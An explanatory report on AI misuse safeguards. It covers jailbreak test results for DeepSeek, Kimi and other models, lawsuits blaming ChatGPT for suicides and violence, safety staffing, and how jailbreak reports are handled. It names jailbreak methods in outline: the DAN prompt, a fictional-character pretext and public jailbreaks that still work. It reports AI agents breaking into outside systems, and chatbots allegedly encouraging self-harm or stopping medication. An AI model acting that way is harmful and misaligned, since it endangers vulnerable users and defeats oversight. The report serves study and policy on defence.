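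Other tests found similar weaknesses on dangerous topics. In September 2025, CAISI reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service did not affect the results. CAISI is also not a neutral judge of Chinese technology. When it published the results, the US commerce secretary said they showed that "American AI dominates".

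FAR.AI, which has no such national role, reached a similar conclusion about a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. In *Security Stress Test*, the model blocked every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but simple attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time. One of them, a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model, still worked without changes.

Chinese developers' models differ, however, in how well they resist jailbreaks. The research group Neo Research found that the three-year-old DAN jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but failed on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. This is an easy test, but it shows that Chinese rules do not necessarily lead to weak safeguards.

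Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, did worse on cyber misuse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack simulated networks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their abilities, so the study can't show whether those safeguards were better than Kimi K3's.

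### Political control and catastrophic misuse

The list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, chemical weapons or malware. In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to pay attention to all three, but only in one general sentence with no test attached, and the 2025 standard's requirements omit that sentence. Broad items on the list, such as terrorism or harm to people's health, could cover some requests for a weapon, but a company could meet the minimums without asking a single question about viruses. TC260's separate AI Safety Governance Framework, which first appeared in September 2024, covers catastrophic misuse more fully, but it offers general guidance and has no comparable pass marks.

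Later rules address other concerns. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. The 2025 standard calls for them to monitor inputs for "adversarial attacks" and inspect models for hidden backdoors. China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported beforehand that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents. This is good evidence that the deadline changed products, but the change concerns how people relate to chatbots rather than how well a model resists jailbreaks.

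Some of the work on political content could also help against catastrophic misuse. A company that already has classifiers, account suspensions and staff to monitor its service can extend them to a new forbidden subject. The government could add a bank of biological questions to the existing tests, or require companies to repeat those tests with jailbreaks, and demand the results through the filing process it already has.

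But censorship can tolerate failures that a defence against biological weapons cannot. Liu and colleagues compare political refusals to what the political scientist Margaret Roberts calls friction, which makes information harder to get but not inaccessible. Friction can be enough for a censor because most people give up. Keywords are also a poor way to sort dual-use requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro's perfect score on direct requests shows that its developer did work on dangerous subjects the standard does not name. The work it left undone was mostly on making the model withstand attackers.

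### What happens when companies release the weights?

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so copies can run without the developer's keyword filters, but political bias learned in training remains in the weights. Even when CAISI ran DeepSeek's models itself, it found that they repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The effect can depend heavily on language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English.

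A model trained on a Chinese chatbot's answers does not necessarily inherit its censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment in which the American company CTGT trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model said the evidence showed they existed. CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts and found that the censorship had not carried over.

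Albergotti concludes that other guardrails must be just as easy to remove. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not examine their general safety refusals, so its experiment doesn't prove this. But users can already retrain open-weight models to answer dangerous requests, so his worry is reasonable.

To keep some control over models that run on a user's own device, the 2025 standard requires companies that offer such a service to include a security module. The module must check replies against a keyword library and update the library whenever the device goes online. Someone abroad who downloads only the weights can run the model without the module.

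## Do lawsuits over harm to users push companies toward stronger safeguards?

Lawsuits have probably pushed companies to strengthen some safeguards, mainly for teenagers and people in crisis. Within weeks after a family filed the first lawsuit blaming ChatGPT for a suicide, OpenAI announced several changes, some of which closely matched the family's requests. Most of these safeguards protect people who are not trying to get around them, so this work overlaps only partly with work on jailbreaks for weapons or hacking. The main legal questions are still unresolved, and most claims about individual cases are unproven.

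### The legal theories

Most of the suits combine three claims: that the product was unreasonably dangerous as built (defective design), that the company did not tell users about a danger it knew of or should have known of (failure to warn), and that it did not take reasonable care (negligence). The first two can also fall under strict liability, where the family does not have to prove that the company was careless. For all three claims, the family must show that the product helped cause the harm, which is difficult with suicide because it usually has several causes.

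Some families also allege that OpenAI broke a criminal law meant to protect people, which can help prove negligence. Four of the first eight cases that lawyers asked a California court to coordinate cite the state's ban on deliberately encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

Companies have three main defences for getting a case dismissed early. The first is that a chatbot is a service, and product liability law covers only products. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The second is that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. The third is Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because the company's own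 model writes the replies.

Families try to avoid the speech defences by suing over a product's design instead of its content. This worked in a social media case against Meta and YouTube, in which a California judge upheld the jury's verdict in June 2026. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. The distinction is harder to draw for a chatbot, because much of its design consists of training that shapes what it says.

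### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in federal court in Florida in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had used Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. Garcia alleged that the app was designed to manipulate users like him and that it presented its characters as real people and even as a lover, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Her complaint was about the app working as intended, not about her son getting around a safeguard.

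Character Technologies argued that courts had consistently dismissed similar claims against media companies, even when speech had allegedly led a minor to suicide. It also argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words, according to AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct*.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but let most of the case proceed. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reported that she wrote that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech. But she said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, and she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. She treated the app as a product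 for claims about alleged defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory". The criticism has some merit, since novels and films are also words that people string together for profit, and courts protect them. But Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, assuming Garcia's allegations were true.

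The parties had settled by January 2026, before the court could rule on whether the design was defective. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written by defence lawyers, treats even whether the chatbot was a product as an open question. Companies could learn from the case that such a claim could survive an early challenge, but not what a safe design would look like.

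### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT began as his homework helper, became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt.

One exchange closely resembles a jailbreak. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, ChatGPT first responded to a question about a method by offering crisis resources. When Adam replied that he was building a character, it gave him the information. The family alleges that ChatGPT had suggested this excuse by offering to help if his questions were for a piece of writing.

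OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam had broken its terms of use by deliberately bypassing its safeguards. It said ChatGPT had pointed him to help more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company blaming his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

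OpenAI will find the word "unforeseeable" hard to defend, because people were publicly using fictional villains to get round ChatGPT's refusals within a week of its launch in 2022. A ban on bypassing safeguards also does little to protect a child in crisis, who is unlikely to read the terms of use. ChatGPT's repeated referrals to help are a stronger argument, because they bear on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The full transcripts are under seal, so outsiders cannot check how fairly either side quotes the conversations.

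The family also alleges that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules. Its July 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, while those from May 2024 stated that it "should not change or quit the conversation", according to TIME. Both versions show that OpenAI had considered the danger. The family's lawyer says the company wanted to keep users engaged, but OpenAI may also have had a good reason, since a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to.

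According to the family, OpenAI's automated filter flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If those figures are right, OpenAI's main failure was how it responded to the warnings. One message with a score of 50% might be a song lyric, but hundreds of flags on the same account are much harder to dismiss as false alarms.

In February 2026, the Superior Court in San Francisco ordered that *Raine* and 11 other cases be handled together (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for Adam's death.

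### Safeguards that weaken over time

OpenAI has acknowledged that a safeguard can fail without an attack. *Helping people when they need it most*, published the week the Raines sued, explains that parts of a model's safety training may "degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. This is probably because developers have mostly used short exchanges to train models to refuse, while a long conversation gives the model a lot of other text to stay consistent with.

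The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, describe this kind of gradual change. In January 2026 he asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. They allege that over three months it led him towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way, and that it alerted nobody when he asked directly about ending his life. He died on 22 April, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Their account includes no jailbreak, and a test that sends a model one disguised request at a time would miss such a failure.

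The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, also do not describe a jailbreak. They allege that ChatGPT planned how she could stop taking her medication and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. They point out that OpenAI's published rules treat refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a limit users cannot override, but give less weight to the guidance on medical advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The comparison is a clever way to argue that a safer design was possible. But it also gives companies a reason to publish less about how their models should behave, because lawyers can use published rules against them.

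### Harm to other people, and suits by governments

Several families blame ChatGPT for violence by its users. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Lawyers for both estates allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, and OpenAI has failed to stop the suit his estate joined, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In another case, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the charge for lack of evidence.

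Victims' families and survivors have also sued OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. One widow alleges that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" in its conversations with the accused man. OpenAI says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that the company had asked the court to dismiss the amended suits as well.

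British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, accusing it of failing to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to TV3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. Suits like this would push companies to review accounts and call the police. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it already bans users for violence and refers some cases to law enforcement. A broad legal duty to warn could prevent some attacks, but it would also encourage the company to read more private conversations and report more innocent people.

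Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also allege that some of ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to get round. Suing over safety claims may avoid part of the argument over speech, because it targets what OpenAI told customers instead of what ChatGPT told users. A company could respond to such suits by testing its safeguards better or by promising less.

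### What changed, and when

| Date | Lawsuit or official action | Change by a company |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI acknowledges that safeguards weaken in long conversations |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry; Garcia testifies to the Senate | OpenAI announces age estimation and launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots | OpenAI publishes test results for an updated GPT-5; Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for minors |
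| January–February 2026 | *Garcia* settles; California coordinates 12 cases against OpenAI | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages and withdraws GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, from ChatGPT |
| May 2026 | The coordinated cases continue | OpenAI describes updates for detecting risk that builds up over time |

Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide* reports that the Raines had asked for age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI soon adopted parental controls and a weaker form of age verification that estimates most users' ages instead of checking them. The changes it announced that autumn did not include the audits or the automatic end to self-harm conversations. It also said it would route some conversations with people in acute distress to a slower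 reasoning model.

The closest match concerns the excuse that a request is for fiction. On 16 September 2025, hours before Garcia and Adam's father testified to the Senate, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers even in creative writing. The lawsuit and the hearing likely influenced this decision, given its timing and content, though OpenAI may already have been working on protections for teenagers.

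OpenAI's own tests suggest that its October update helped. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of suicide-related replies meeting OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91%, and that the model was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. Even 95% reliability leaves a serious risk for someone who has many such conversations. If each had an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 20 conversations would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

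Mathias Habib died six months after OpenAI published those results. If his parents' account is accurate, the new safeguards failed in the situation they were meant for. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates OpenAI made in May 2026, three weeks after his death and five months before his parents sued. Their lawsuit cannot have prompted those updates, but earlier suits could have.

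### Inquiries and companion-chatbot laws

In September 2025, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. The companies included Character Technologies, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The orders did not require any particular safeguard.

State laws went further by requiring specific safeguards. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to adopt and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by violations of California's law can sue, so it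 may lead to more lawsuits. Neither state's law specifies how well safeguards must work in long conversations.

Lawmakers proposed further measures early in 2026. A Florida bill would have given parents more oversight of children's use of AI, and a California bill would have paused sales of AI toys for four years, according to Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026).

### Does this work compete with biological and cyber safeguards?

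Protecting users from harm and preventing misuse rely on some of the same technology. Account monitoring that catches a spy who splits an attack into separate requests could also reveal that a teenager's conversations have grown darker over months. Both also need classifiers that stay accurate in long conversations and staff who can review urgent cases quickly.

Other work has little use outside its own area. Age estimation and parental controls do not stop an adult who wants a pathogen, and a psychiatrist cannot judge whether a laboratory protocol would work. The goals can also conflict, since a biological classifier should cut off a dangerous answer at once, whereas a chatbot may do more good by continuing to talk to a suicidal person and guiding them towards help.

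User protection and safeguards against biological and cyber misuse probably compete for the engineers who train models and build classifiers. Lawsuits strengthen the case for user protection because they bring named victims, bad publicity and potentially large damages. But a company's own safety framework can make biological and cyber safeguards a condition of release. OpenAI kept adding cyber safeguards in 2026 while the lawsuits multiplied, so that work was not entirely displaced. User protection may still have slowed it, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing how OpenAI divided its staff.

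## Who was hired to do this work, and who paid for it?

The teams that build safeguards were shaped by trust-and-safety staff, who had enforced the rules of social media and other online services, and by researchers who had spent years attacking neural networks. AI companies seldom publish how many of either they employ. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which moved many people into safeguards and security in spring 2026, some only temporarily. Researchers outside the companies rely on grants and bounties, and some complain that the bounty programmes stop them from discussing what they find.

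### From content moderation to chatbots

Trust-and-safety staff decide what people may do on a service and deal with those who break the rules. Dave Willner joined Facebook in 2008 to help users reset their passwords. He became one of its first moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. After a similar job at Airbnb, he became OpenAI's first head of trust and safety.

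He took that post in February 2022, according to NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down*. This was nine months before ChatGPT's release, so OpenAI can't have hired him in response to jailbreaks of ChatGPT. The social media layoffs of late 2022 and 2023 also came too late to explain his move, though they may have made it easier to recruit others. He left in July 2023 because the job's growing demands were affecting his family life.

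Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes what people with this background do at an AI company. Its Safeguards team combines specialists in policy, enforcement and threat intelligence with data scientists and engineers. Much of the work would be familiar to a social media moderator. The team writes the usage policy, warns or bans users, and compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Before a product launches, the team also looks for ways people could abuse it. When it found that a tool for operating computers could help spammers, it added new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

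A written policy is of little use across millions of conversations unless software can apply it, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do. Willner later moved in the same direction by co-founding Zentropi, which makes a small language model for classifying content, according to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard.

### From attacking image classifiers to guarding chatbots

Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break many defences of image classifiers and then several chatbots, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. He explained in *Career Update* (2025) that getting permission to publish had become much harder during his seven years at Google. He thought research on security flaws should be open by default, and DeepMind's leaders did not seem to agree.

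He had other options, including a university job and a new security nonprofit that several potential funders were interested in. He chose Anthropic mainly because he wanted to influence the design of large models before their release, which is easiest at a company that trains them. Commercial success helped attract him indirectly, by concentrating the most important models in a few companies. He did not mention any law, government demand or public embarrassment.

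Researchers like Carlini brought the habit of attacking a defence as hard as possible before trusting it. Trust-and-safety staff knew more about what real offenders do, such as opening new accounts after a ban. A company needs both kinds of expertise, because a classifier that blocks every prompt designed to fool it can still miss a scammer whose messages all look innocent.

Adam Gleave, another specialist in attacks on AI, had found ways to beat a superhuman Go-playing program. After his doctorate and a short time at Google DeepMind, he chose to work outside the large companies and founded FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the jailbreak leaderboard.

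### OpenAI's changing safety teams

By December 2023, OpenAI had split its safety work between teams. Safety Systems prevented misuse of current models, while Superalignment worked on the safety of future models far more capable than people, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power. It closed the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

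| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Johannes Heidecke succeeds Lilian Weng as head of safety systems |
| May 2024 | OpenAI closes Superalignment |
| October 2024 | OpenAI closes its AGI Readiness team after its leader, Miles Brundage, resigns |
| February 2026 | OpenAI closes Mission Alignment, Superalignment's successor, after 16 months |
| July 2026 | OpenAI puts its safety teams under a research executive, and Heidecke leaves |

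The Safety Systems team, whose work was closest to jailbreak resistance, outlasted three teams with more distant concerns. One would expect this if customers and officials mostly wanted protection from today's misuse. But Superalignment and AGI Readiness also lost their leaders, and that alone may explain why those two closed.

OpenAI also offered high pay for someone to oversee the most dangerous risks. In 2024 it moved its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to a job focused on AI reasoning. In December 2025 it advertised the preparedness post at about $550,000 a year, according to Fortune (2025). That is at least seven times the likely wage bill for all the attacks in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that the job went to Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic. His move strengthened OpenAI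 without adding anyone to the field.

OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026 put safety under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research department has less power to stop a launch. Less than three months later, OpenAI still held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

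Other senior people left that summer, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the outside organisation investigating the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but he believed it was for warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing the three for raising safety concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

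Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The dispute mainly concerned misalignment, but it could affect jailbreak research too, because outside testers need company staff who feel free to talk to them.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic set up its Safeguards Research Team in 2025, after releasing Constitutional Classifiers. The announcement listed ten people, led by Mrinank Sharma, the first-named researcher on the classifiers paper. The team was to study jailbreak robustness, automated red-teaming and monitoring, working with the larger Safeguards organisation, which writes policies and runs the protections.

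Ten is one of the few absolute numbers that any company has given for such work, but it does not include everyone at Anthropic who worked on jailbreaks. It excludes the larger organisation, and the ten people also planned to study misalignment. Anthropic created the team after doing the research, so the team is better seen as a result of that research than as its cause.

Sharma resigned in February 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Some commentators thought he was objecting to compromises on safety, but his letter was cryptic and quoted poets, according to NDTV. The letter is weak evidence about how Anthropic was treating its safeguards.

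Commercial pressure may have driven some researchers away from Google DeepMind. One former engineer told Fortune (2026) that people who joined before 2023 expected a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Carlini had a different complaint, about permission to publish, but a company competing to sell a product has more reason to control what its staff publish about the product's flaws.

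### How many people moved to safeguards?

A safety team can grow and still become a smaller share of a company's staff if the rest of the company grows faster. Fortune reported that research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. At 152% a year, Anthropic's research and engineering staff would become about 16 times as large in three years (2.52³), so a safeguards team that grew tenfold over the same period would shrink as a share of that staff.

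Before launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic doubled its cyber safeguards staff in one month. At the company's average growth rate, that would have taken about nine months. Anthropic transferred people from other teams to do it, so cyber safeguards took up a larger share of its staff, at least for a while. But the company did not say how large the group was or how many people stayed after the launch. It also did not give the size of the team it was creating to watch for jailbreak reports day and night.

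In a related effort, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The effort began in early April, and the company disclosed it on 31 August 2026. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

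Pausing most new features is costly for a company that sells software, so it is stronger evidence of a change in priorities than a promise to hire. However, most of the results Anthropic lists concern its own computers. For example, it reduced the number of accounts with access to its models' weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. These measures help prevent misuse by making a model harder to steal, since a thief could remove the safeguards. But they don't stop customers from using prompts to get around those safeguards.

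The two figures may also overlap, because the doubling happened during the larger effort and researchers who moved to safeguards could be counted in both. Both figures come only from Anthropic.

The effort began two months before the government's directive on Fable 5 and nearly four months before Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into other organisations' systems, so neither can have started it. Anthropic says its security team saw that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and that the company's own use of AI agents had outgrown its controls. On this account, more capable models drove the change without outside demand.

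### Grants, bounties and outside testers

AI companies also fund outside research. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, runs an AI Safety Fund, which made its first grants in April 2024 and announced more recipients in December 2025, according to the Forum's *Publications*. The Forum also announced grant-making on biological risks in June 2025. These grants are consistent with the companies' 2023 promises to advance research on misuse, but the dates alone don't establish how much new work the money paid for.

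Some public money comes through the UK AI Security Institute. Beaumont (2025) reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's programmes for outside researchers had attracted thousands of proposals. This suggests that many people wanted to do this work but lacked funding, though the programmes covered AI security broadly, not only jailbreaks. The institute also worked with Gray Swan, a testing company, on attacks against AI agents that identified 62,000 vulnerabilities, though many of these could be repeated successes against the same few weaknesses.

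Developers also hire testers. FAR.AI attacks models before release for companies including OpenAI, and after release for governments and bodies including the EU's AI Office. A tester that depends on a developer for work has a reason to judge it leniently, so FAR.AI's leaderboard, on which OpenAI did well, deserves some caution. However, the group says it has found universal jailbreaks in models from every leading developer.

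Bounties let a company buy a lot of effort cheaply. Participants in the trial of Anthropic's first classifiers spent at least 3,000 hours on it, so a full prize of $15,000 would have come to at most $5 an hour. Most bounty hunters get nothing, so people who need a regular income have good reason to take a job at an AI company instead.

Some "security" spending pays for work other than preventing jailbreaks. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a project with the security firm Cathedral, whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in the company's own systems. OpenAI was also improving its bug bounties. Counting such work could easily inflate an estimate of what OpenAI spends on resisting misuse.

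### Why is it hard to report a jailbreak?

A researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak may have no safe place to send it. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he received only an automated reply.

They report that only OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders a definite way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme. Google argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and relied on feedback buttons in its products. These buttons let users mark a reply as unsafe but not explain the method that produced it.

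Even the two better companies attach conditions, especially for weapons:

| | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | People the company accepts | Anyone |
| Payment | Bounties | None |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Required | Not required |
| Telling the public | Only with the company's consent | Allowed once the timing is agreed with Anthropic |
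| Telling other developers | Legally unclear | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference in Anthropic's rules to outside pressure, since the company opened the cyber programme just after the government had made it take Fable 5 offline. The timing supports them, but biology also warrants more secrecy because a company can repair a software flaw within days, while a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous. That justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but it is a much weaker reason for Anthropic's ban on discussing jailbreaks it has already fixed.

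Researchers also face legal risk, because looking for harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies, and the usual legal protections for security testers may not apply. The companies grade reports of failures themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to call a serious failure minor. Although FAR.AI knows many of the people involved, Gleave says companies dispute its severity ratings and decide alone when to fix a flaw.

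Lawsuits could make companies even less willing to listen. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's dangers might later help someone prove negligence. If so, the threat of liability gives companies a reason to leave reports unanswered as well as to build better safeguards. No direct evidence shows that this explains SpaceXAI's silence, which could also be due to a small or disorganised safety team.

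Some researchers respond by refusing to take part. When OpenAI opened a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the technology forum Hacker News complained that the agreement would silence them and that they could not appeal if the company rejected a report. Others publish their jailbreaks on social media, where criminals can copy them before the developer fixes them. Anthropic has warned that malicious researchers may sell jailbreaks on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

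Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria and let researchers describe their work in general terms once a flaw is fixed. They also want researchers to be free to warn governments and other affected companies. The Forum's members have had an agreement to share information about threats since March 2025, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to use it more and publish how often they do.

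They also propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would work in four steps:

1. A researcher submits a jailbreak once, after an identity check.
2. The clearinghouse grades it against a common standard, with help from outside specialists.
3. It tells every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and allows a limited period for repairs.
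4. When that period ends, it pays the researcher from a fund supported by the developers and helps them publish.

A clearinghouse would remove the need for personal contacts and make it harder for one company to suppress a finding. But it would hold working jailbreaks, which thieves and foreign intelligence agencies would want. It would also take money from the companies whose failures it grades, and would need their cooperation. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws to the Carnegie Mellon centre, but developers do not have to act on the reports.

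## How did this demand change what robustness researchers study?

Robustness researchers used to study mainly whether a tiny change to a picture could make a model mislabel it. By 2024, many were studying whether a user could get a chatbot to help with a crime, and they took their lists of prohibited requests largely from AI companies' usage policies. This is good evidence that commercial and political demand shaped what they studied. There is much less evidence that misuse research displaced research on misalignment. After developers' own agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, companies soon changed their controls, but researchers' shared tests still focused on misuse.

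### From altered pictures to harmful requests

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists common reasons researchers had for studying adversarial examples before chatbots. One was security, since somebody might attack the system. Another was scientific and did not depend on products, criminals or laws. A model could label pictures more accurately than people and still do no better than random guessing after small changes to the pictures, so robustness was a form of progress that ordinary accuracy did not measure.

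Five years later, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, began with malicious use and cited President Biden's executive order. They contrasted the older problem with theirs:

| | Adversarial examples | Automated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker does | Alters an existing input | Writes a new input from scratch |
| Inputs allowed | Small changes that keep the meaning | Anything |
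| Usual target | A model that sorts inputs into categories | A model that generates text or other content |
| Aim of adversarial training | Keep the output stable when the input changes slightly | Restrict what the model can output |

Mazeika and colleagues wanted to ensure that models "never engage in specified harmful behaviors". This is close to the worst-case reliability that Christiano wanted in 2018, but it covers only specified behaviours, which is a large difference. Christiano had worried that nobody could write down a precise definition of catastrophe. Mazeika and colleagues avoided that problem by listing particular behaviours, most of them far less serious than a catastrophe.

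There seems to be no good count of how many researchers made this change. Mazeika and colleagues compared ten earlier papers on automated red-teaming of language models, one from 2022, eight from 2023 and one from 2024. The jump in 2023 fits the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but the ten papers were chosen for comparison and may not represent the field.

Researchers also moved from hardening a single model to defending the whole system around it. In early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues tested only defences inside the model, such as refusal training. They knew that companies relied most on external filters, but a fair test of a filter needs attacks designed for it, which makes large comparisons difficult. Companies then invested heavily in classifiers and monitoring. By July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributed the strongest safeguards FAR.AI had tested to "more than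 a year of steady investment in layered defenses".

### How benchmarks defined the problem

Jailbreak research badly needed a benchmark, a shared test that lets researchers compare results. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different ways of evaluating attacks, and showed that changing only the length of the replies could shift an attack's measured success rate by up to 30%.

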